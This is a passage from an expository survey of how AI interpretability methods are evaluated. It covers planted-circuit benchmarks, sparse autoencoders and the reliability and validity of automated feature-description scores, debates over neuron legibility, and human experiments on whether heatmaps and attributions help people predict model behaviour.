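Later results leave this gap open. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. The best entries scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen-2.5, which is close to perfect, but the paper gives no scores for them on the planted circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says there is still no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers. The paper adds cases to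 InterpBench because the benchmark had too few to train a circuit-finding method that works across networks.

MIB also tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If the researcher replaces that 1 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32. Methods whose training was guided by the hypothesised calculation did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. In this part of the benchmark, the mechanism is a hypothesis about the model, so a method can also fail because the model adds in some other way.

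### From constructed cases to natural ones

Results do not always carry over, even between constructed benchmarks. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI, but narrowly beat integrated gradients on the VGG16 network in FunnyBirds. The benchmarks differ in their networks, target region sizes and scores, so an engineer cannot apply either benchmark's ranking to a different network.

Hesse and colleagues say their findings appear to translate well to real data, because several agree with earlier studies. They also tried photographic backgrounds and textured birds, which hardly changed the scores because the networks learned to ignore them. In natural data, however, the background often helps with the task, so a network may not learn to ignore it. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on natural images. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises the same concern about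 planted circuits, which may not resemble those that form in ordinary training.

Planted cues are also unusually strong. A network that switches its answer 85 per cent of the time when a tag appears has a cruder fault than many that engineers are likely to meet. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 image models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as on an object's colour or background, each with adjustable strength. Researchers can use these models to measure how weak a cue can become before a method misses it. Until they do, failures on constructed cases are more informative than successes, because a method that misses a strong cue is unlikely to find a subtle one.

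## Scores that language models give to descriptions of a model's internal features

Engineers also want to know what the units inside a language model respond to, but they rarely have a planted answer to check an explanation against. The neuron, the obvious unit to study, is a single number that the network computes at each step. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are hard for people to understand because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

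Many researchers therefore turned from neurons to learned features, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder. One autoencoder can produce more than 100,000 features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write a description of each feature and score how good it is.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each token, a layer of the model holds a list of numbers x, its activation. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, the model represents more features than the list has numbers. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and x is the sum of the few that are active:

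x = Σ aⱼfⱼ.

Here fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength, which is usually zero. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from x alone. It has two steps:

z = σ(Wx + b), and then x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder (W and b) computes a strength zⱼ for each learned feature, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder (D and c) uses the remaining ones to rebuild the activation as x̂. Column j of D is the autoencoder's estimate of a feature's direction. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

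‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. Suppose the activation x is (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third does so alone with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

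In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The autoencoders had 73,728 learned features, or 32 for each number in the layer's activations. Some autoencoder designs replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. *TopK* keeps only the k strongest features at each token, while *BatchTopK* applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens.

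The training objective does not measure whether any individual feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, so a small reconstruction error shows only that the features together can rebuild the activation.

### One feature through the pipeline

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated scoring in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's descriptions in their study captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Researchers soon applied the same procedure to learned features.

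van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use a typical version. Imagine a feature that is active on words about freezing. The pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model on 10,000 passages of 32 tokens and keep the ten that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the *explainer*, with the activating tokens highlighted. It writes a description of one or two sentences, such as "words about freezing and cold storage".
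3. Give the description to a language model acting as the *scorer*, which uses it to predict where the feature is active.

The last step is forward simulation with a language model in place of the person. Researchers measure its success in several ways.

*Simulation*, the original score, asks for a predicted activation at every token:

| Token | Keep | the | fish | frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (a) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
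| Predicted activation (p) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows,

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Here it is 40 / √(24 × 75), or 0.94. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0. The correlation ignores scale, so it does not matter that the prediction reaches 10 while the feature reaches only 6. But the scorer missed the weak response to "fish", which lowers the result slightly.

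Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that need less. In one, *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and classifies each by whether it activates the feature. Suppose it classifies 8 of 10 active passages and 7 of 10 inactive ones correctly. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates, (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. A scorer that labelled every passage active would get all the active ones right and all the inactive ones wrong, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 however many passages of each kind there were. When all answers are yes or no, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC used for planted circuits.

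*Fuzzing* tests whether a description picks out the right tokens as well as the right passages. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. It should accept a mark on "frozen" and reject one on "Keep".

*Purity* tests whether the feature responds strongly to anything besides the described concept. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, and the software discards unclear cases and sorts the rest by how strongly they activate the feature, strongest first. Suppose five passages remain, and the first, second and fourth are about freezing. The share of passages about freezing is 1 in the first passage alone, 1 in the first two and ¾ in the first four. The purity score is the average of these shares, 0.92. If the feature also responded strongly to news about frozen bank accounts, those passages would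 rank near the top and lower the score.

### What happens when the measurement is repeated

Researchers use these scores to claim that one autoencoder design is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are reliable enough to support such claims. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They tried four text collections, five random draws of example passages, two explainers and three rewordings of each description. For comparison, they scored three autoencoder designs with everything else fixed.

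The table gives each source's share of the variation, in per cent, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw of examples | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
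| Autoencoder design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Autoencoder design, which researchers want to compare, explains almost none of the variation except in detection on Apertus. Some percentages in the paper's text differ from these but lead to the same conclusion. Because design explains so little, a modest difference in scores between two papers could easily come from their pipelines. The scores may still be able to detect a better design, since the three designs tested may be about equally interpretable.

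Scores can reasonably depend on the text collection, since a feature for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. Differences caused by the random draw can't be justified in this way, because the feature and the collection stay the same.

To measure how well one feature's score holds up, van der Ben and colleagues used the *intraclass correlation*:

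ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

Variance within a feature is how much its score changes when only the pipeline changes. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means perfect consistency, and the study treats values below 0.5 as poor. Detection was consistent when only the wording changed, with an ICC of 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus, but these fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when the draw changed. Simulation had ICCs slightly below zero across draws, so scores from one draw gave no information about scores from another. Fuzzing had ICCs of at most 0.35 under every change, including rewording that kept the meaning.

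An average over many features can hide this instability, as in this example with three features:

| Feature | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A scoring method's average can stay the same across draws even when its ranking of features changes. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over five draws, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. The average simulation score also varied, from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, compared with 0.57 to 0.71 across text collections.

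An engineer who uses the scores to find faults, and can examine only the ten features rated most interpretable, would get a different ten after another random draw.

Comparing the descriptions does not reveal how unstable the scores are. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced almost identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. This variation must have come mainly from the passages used for scoring. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer of each model, so scores from other set-ups may be more or less stable. They also had the scorer write the rewordings, which may make the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are.

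### Scores earned without reading the description

A reliable score can still be invalid if something other than the description produces it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for clues in the test passages themselves, using fuzzing results for 500 features of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The results were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing learned features.

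The software that made these tests used different rules to mark tokens in active and inactive passages. In an active passage, it marked every token with at least 30 per cent of the passage's highest activation. In an inactive passage, it marked as many tokens as had any activation in an average active passage, rounded up. If the activations in a typical active passage are 0, 1, 2 and 10, the software marks only the last token in that passage but three tokens in each inactive passage. Over all the stored tests, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

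A simple rule can exploit this difference by answering "no" whenever a passage has the number of marks given to inactive passages. The rule uses neither the description nor the text, yet it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given both.

Chen gives the rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks on inactive passages. A weaker version infers this number from the unlabelled passages by assuming that the largest number of marks belongs to the inactive ones. In a test that Chen had specified in advance, the weaker version scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. For a second model, Gemma-2-2B, there were only 27 stored tests, too few to settle whether the weaker version scores higher.

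Simulation data also contain patterns that can raise a score regardless of the description. Neuronpedia's passages are 17 tokens long and usually have the strongest activation in the middle. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73. Similarly, always pointing at the centre of the photograph does well in the pointing game. OpenAI's 2023 data mix strongly activating passages with random ones. On 400 neurons from these data, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16. Predicting the passage's average activation for every token would score 0.29.

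These results discredit the absolute values of many scores. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is well above the chance level of 0.5, but below the 0.97 that a rule can score without reading anything. Chen found no clear evidence that the clues also change which feature or autoencoder scores higher.

Chen compared scores for 49 features on the stored passages and on natural text cut at random places. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.73, and the test Chen had specified in advance did not show that the clues changed the ranking. However, the test was weak, because when Chen planted a clue in about half the features, it did not detect the harm in any of 200 trials.

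Chen obtained a stronger result by giving inactive passages the same pattern of marks as active ones, which removed the clues and lowered the counting rule's score to 0.50, the level of guessing. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two language models that produced the stored results, changed by only 0.001, so it apparently had not relied on the marks, although it could have. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, so it may have used the marks' position. When Chen rescored two autoencoders whose published fuzzing scores differ by 0.03, removing the clues hardly changed the gap. Published rankings may therefore be right, but the scores alone do not establish that.

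### Random networks and random directions

Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps by randomising the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to learned features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random parameters. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

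In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions were nearly the same. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so the same word had a different representation every time. Scores then fell almost to chance. Random networks seem to produce features that can be described well as long as each word has a consistent representation.

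One explanation is that a random network preserves the identity of the words it receives. An autoencoder can then find a feature for a single word, and a description such as "the word *cold*" is easy to write and to score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In random networks, features tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. The fuzzing score does not capture this difference.

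The descriptions from random networks may be accurate. Yona and Greenfeld make a similar defence of heatmaps that stay the same when the network is randomised, arguing that the same answer can be right for both networks. A high score supports the claim that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not the stronger claim that the model learned something of interest. However, scores separated trained from random networks better in small Pythia models, and earlier work on a one-layer model found a clear difference.

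Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, in another they let the directions move only slightly from a random start, and in a third they fixed the encoder at random values, so that chance determined which inputs activated each feature. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's stored knowledge, they scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72. The randomised versions should have done much worse if the usual scores show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

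The restricted autoencoders are still partly trained. With a random decoder, for example, training can still choose when each feature is active, which is what a description has to predict. Even so, the small gap seriously weakens any claim that 0.90 proves the directions are correct.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations of 100 numbers, which they built by combining 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in these activations. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. This failure is worrying for fault-finding because a rare behaviour could depend on a direction that the autoencoder never finds.

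### The "atomic interpretable unit" proposal

Scores for single descriptions say little about whether a whole set of features is any good. The benchmark SAEBench covers more ground, with eight metrics for rebuilding activations, detecting concepts, interpretability and separating features from one another. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that nobody has said what goal these metrics serve together. Their proposal, from October 2026, is that learned features should be *atomic interpretable units*, the basic pieces in which people explain the model. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one. From this they derive five requirements:

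- Each feature represents one concept.
- No two features represent the same concept.
- The features cover all the concepts that matter.
- Every feature is in use.
- Only a few features are active on any one input, so that people can follow the explanation.

They then argue that a plain average over features gives a misleading picture of the first requirement, because a few features do much of the work. They measure a feature's *dominance* by its share of the total activation on an input:

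ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σ |fⱼ(x)|,

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on input x. Suppose 99 features have an interpretability score of 0.9, and one has a score of 0.5 but accounts for 30 per cent of the activation. The plain average is 0.896. Weighted by dominance, it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input; in some autoencoders, they accounted for more than 30 per cent. The dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the others and more likely to duplicate one another. An average score that weights all features equally can therefore be high even when the features that appear in most explanations are harder to understand than the rest.

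Rare features cause a different problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so it can't be used to check the feature's description.

Weighting by dominance is a sensible correction for explaining typical outputs. It is less suitable for finding rare faults, where the most important feature may be one that is almost never active. A large activation also may not have a large effect on the output. The one-to-one ideal is even harder to apply, because nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, and whether "dog" and "poodle" count as one concept or two depends on the question. Zhang and Wang accept that, for ordinary models, their first requirement can be checked only indirectly, using the kinds of descriptions and scores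 they want to improve.

### The case for automated scores

The main argument for these scores is scale, because people could not score every feature of even one large autoencoder. Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features under each condition, which took 23,665 calls to language models and about 24 hours for all the Pythia experiments. Experiments that switch features on and off give stronger evidence about what the features do, but do not yet scale to millions of features. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep using automated scoring, but more carefully.

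Chen showed with natural text that scorers can also respond to the description itself. He cut the passages at random places so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right description, and 0.01 when it was given another feature's description. Most of the 0.33 came from telling tokens apart within a passage, which requires more than recognising the topic. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored 0.19 with the right description and 0.02 with a wrong one. These correlations are far below perfect, but the difference between right and wrong descriptions is good evidence that the scores measure whether a description fits its feature.

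Swapping the descriptions is one of the most useful checks, and it requires only a second scoring run. Chen would count a score as evidence about a description only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the description, and no longer is when the descriptions are swapped. He also wants researchers to cut passages at random places, mark active and inactive passages in the same way, and report how much of a simulation score comes from differences within passages.

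Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the measurement with several random draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the top features in different draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both recommend random baselines, which show how much of a score an untrained network or a random direction would also get. These checks address different failures. For example, a score based on a clue in the data could be perfectly repeatable and so pass the test proposed by van der Ben and colleagues.

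Better descriptions would also help. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague descriptions partly to using a single summary for a unit that responds to several things. Its system splits the unit's behaviour into separate patterns, describes each one, and revises the descriptions by comparing them with the unit's real activations.

### When a feature is active and what it does

All four scores test whether a description predicts *when* a feature is active, but an engineer who wants to repair a model needs to know what the feature changes. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) find this without collecting any text. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token. The result shows which tokens the feature makes more likely, such as "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice"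 and "chilled" for one feature of Gemma-2-9B.

They then checked the predictions by switching features off in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each feature whose favoured tokens shared a theme with a feature of similar size whose favoured tokens did not. Switching off the feature with the shared theme had the larger effect on its top token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer.

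On average, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models had such a theme. The exact share depends on a threshold that Liu and Deng chose, but it suggests that many features have no simple effect on particular words. Some may have other effects, such as influencing which earlier tokens the next layer draws on. A language model asked to summarise the text around such a feature will still produce a description, which may even score well, but the engineer will not learn from it what happens when the feature is switched off.

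### Are neurons legible after all?

Autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed too confusing to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and co-wrote the 2023 OpenAI work.

Cammarata's argument starts with Inception v1, the network containing the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He says that flaws in the network's design and weak tools for inspecting it made its later layers look incoherent. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with more modern design features, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that he now thinks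 the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both.

He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to detect related things step by step. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

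Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron *poles* (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. He contrasts this with the 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

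The two figures come from different models, and the 2023 figure counts neurons while the new one counts poles. The 2023 figure also required a description to predict a neuron's activity, whereas the new one comes from preliminary audits of what each pole responds to. The increase therefore does not show how much clearer neurons have become. Cammarata says the number depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how far the audit extends into weak activations, and he warns against reducing a network to one "cleanliness" score.

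Chris Potts of Stanford University goes further and considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another critic, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone could know the main function of most neurons without knowing how they produce an answer together.

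*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026), a companion study of another Qwen model, gave the idea firmer support. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of the neuron activations studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that the strong activations matter most. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and described each one. Using a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

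That 95 per cent is a detection score, and random text makes detection fairly easy because a passage about ice stands out among passages on arbitrary subjects. Tigges and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to pass by accident. They replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description and measured how well the model then worked. Switching the neuron off had damaged the model's performance, and the predicted values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that this method could have repaired. A good result requires the description to preserve what the neuron contributes to the model, which is closer to what an engineer needs than a correlation.

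In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds the same name, "John", in two contexts that look unrelated, text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John.

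## Experiments with people: whether an explanation improves understanding or decisions

A heatmap or a description of a neuron is useful only if it helps its reader do something better. Researchers cannot establish this from computed scores or by using a language model in place of the reader, so they give explanations to people and measure what those people can do afterwards. The results range from large benefits to none, partly because the experiments measure different things.

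### Predicting a model, trusting it and working with it

In forward simulation, people have to predict a model's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. If a bank's model refuses everyone with a certain postcode, they should predict a refusal even for a reliable applicant from that postcode.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns this into a score by comparing people who have an explanation with people who do not:

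utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

If people predict 70 per cent of outputs correctly with an explanation and 55 per cent without one, the utility is 0.15. The survey's *debugging utility* is calculated in the same way, but from the errors people fix. That is closer to what an engineer wants, but fixing an error usually takes much longer than predicting an output.

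Researchers measure trust and satisfaction with questionnaires, but a person can trust a model without knowing what it will do. *Joint accuracy* is how often a person reaches the correct decision with the model's help. A doctor who copies every output of a good model has high joint accuracy but may understand nothing about the model.

Forward simulation can also mislead, because an explanation may give the answer away. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical method whose heatmaps encode only the predicted class. Participants who saw these heatmaps during the test would predict the model's output perfectly without learning how the model works. In the paper's own experiments, participants saw explanations only during training.

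### Heatmaps with a known share of errors

Baer and colleagues left the heatmap visible during the test but designed it so that it could not reveal the answer. Each input was a randomly wandering curve of 200 points, with a 30-point peak or valley added somewhere along it. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the heatmap to know which one had been added. They still had to look at the curve to see whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley.

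Because there was no real model, the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. They could shift the highlighted region sideways until it covered a chosen share of the correct region. They assigned 200 people to four levels of explanation correctness. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted which class the AI would assign to 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

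| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100. The comparison between 100 and 85 was inconclusive, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70 and 55 the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which more errors do not reduce accuracy further.

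A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing is a simpler explanation than a threshold and would fit the averages as well. People's accuracy fell by similar amounts when the heatmap's correctness dropped from 100 to 85 per cent (6.6 points) and from 85 to 70 per cent (8.1 points). At 70 per cent they were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall further. Under either explanation, a heatmap that was 70 per cent correct was nearly useless for this task. For comparison, integrated gradients put 71 per cent of its attribution inside the right object on CLEVR-XAI, although a misplaced highlight probably does less harm on a picture of a recognisable object than on a random curve.

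The averages also don't show how unevenly participants performed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves, while many others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmap therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

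After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who saw correct heatmaps and predicted the AI well, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 named no pattern. Some may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without being able to describe it, and short answers about abstract curves are hard to classify. But an engineer who predicts a model's output well and wrongly believes that it uses the trend would try to repair the wrong thing. Across all the groups, about one participant in nine described only the highlighting and not the curve.

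People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40 and 37 per cent in the two groups whose accuracy was close to chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise.

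Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment does not show how much better a correct heatmap is than none. It also does not show whether the poor heatmaps distracted participants from the part of the curve that mattered or merely failed to help.

### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

An engineer choosing between real explanation methods cannot set their correctness and has to rely on scores such as deletion. Colin and colleagues tested whether deletion scores predict how much a method helps people. They recruited 1,150 participants for three tasks, each with two classes:

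- Huskies and wolves, with a network that relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal.
- Leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by overall shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused.

Participants saw five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones, and did this three times. The network had misclassified half of the dog and fox images, so recognising the animals did not help participants predict its answers. One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps computed from the image alone, without using the network, to check whether any coloured picture would make people pay more attention.

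The usefulness score divides accuracy with an explanation by accuracy without one and combines the three sessions, so 1 means no benefit:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
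| Heatmap that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84 per cent of outputs, compared with 63 per cent for people without heatmaps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant benefits on this task. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so on the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

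The result for huskies and wolves suggests that heatmaps can help people find faults, because the network had a real fault and heatmaps helped ordinary people anticipate its effects. It was a favourable case, however, because snow is easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it. The heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested did not reliably reveal a blurred background.

Deletion scores did not explain these results. They did not indicate that heatmaps would fail on the foxes, and on the other two tasks some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. This evidence comes from only 18 combinations of method and task. Baer and colleagues add that the methods also differ in appearance and complexity, and that the differences between their scores may be too small to affect people. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since it shows the network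 images with holes in them. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Large errors in a heatmap make people's predictions worse, but a slightly better deletion score is no reason to expect a more useful explanation.

Baer and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between metrics and how well people performed when working with an image classifier. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods and found that the best one depended on whether they used questionnaires, prediction tasks or computed metrics.

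Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A highlighted ear could matter for its size, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more alike, and on the foxes the similarity was high for every method. This is a correlation across few tasks, but it agrees with the remark by Selvaraju and colleagues that highlighting a cat does not explain the label "tiger cat".

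### Feeling able to predict

People who were close to guessing gave high ratings, so it is unclear what such ratings measure. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." They then compared people's answers with their actual predictions.

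One experiment used a system that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a fixed score for each word. The system made systematic mistakes, such as treating "don't" differently from "do not". Each of 200 participants saw 20 labelled reviews and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each word as a heatmap or a bar chart. Because the system only added up word scores, these explanations were faithful by construction.

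The format of the explanation affected how predictable the system felt (p = 0.03), with heatmaps making it feel more predictable than bar charts did. Format had no detectable effect on how well people predicted the system's behaviour (p = 0.24). The researchers also made some versions of the system partly random. People predicted these versions less well, but did not feel that they were less predictable. Across all participants, the simple correlation between how predictable the system felt and the number of correct predictions was only 0.05, although a more flexible statistical model linked a stronger feeling of predictability to moderately better predictions. People with more trust in the system predicted its behaviour less well.

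The experiment's failure to find an effect on predictions is weaker evidence than the effect it found on feelings. Each group had only 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Participants could also judge without help whether a review was positive. The explanations showed how much each word mattered but not whether it counted for or against a positive label, and other research suggests that this omission makes explanations much harder to use.

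### How people reason from attributions

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied that difference. Participants used five attributes to predict an AI's output for wines, plots of forest or people's incomes. Some saw signed attributions, with bars pointing towards one label or the other. Others saw unsigned importance scores, which kept only the support for the predicted label and set everything else to zero.

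Twenty students first thought aloud while they worked. With signed attributions, they all used the same strategy: they added up the bars on each side and chose the side with more. With unsigned scores they used several:

- Some worked out from earlier examples which way each attribute pushed, and then added up the scores as if they were signed.
- Some looked at the most important attributes and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
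- Some looked for patterns in the scores themselves and ignored the values. One student thought the wine was of one type whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. This is a mistake, because the importance of an attribute depends on its value.

Others became confused and ignored the explanation. In the words of one student, "sometimes it was wrong anyway."

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 335 people. Those who had trained with either kind of explanation were generally better at predicting the AI's behaviour after the explanations were removed than those who had never seen any, though statistical significance varied between datasets. When explanations were visible during the test, signed attributions gave the best results.

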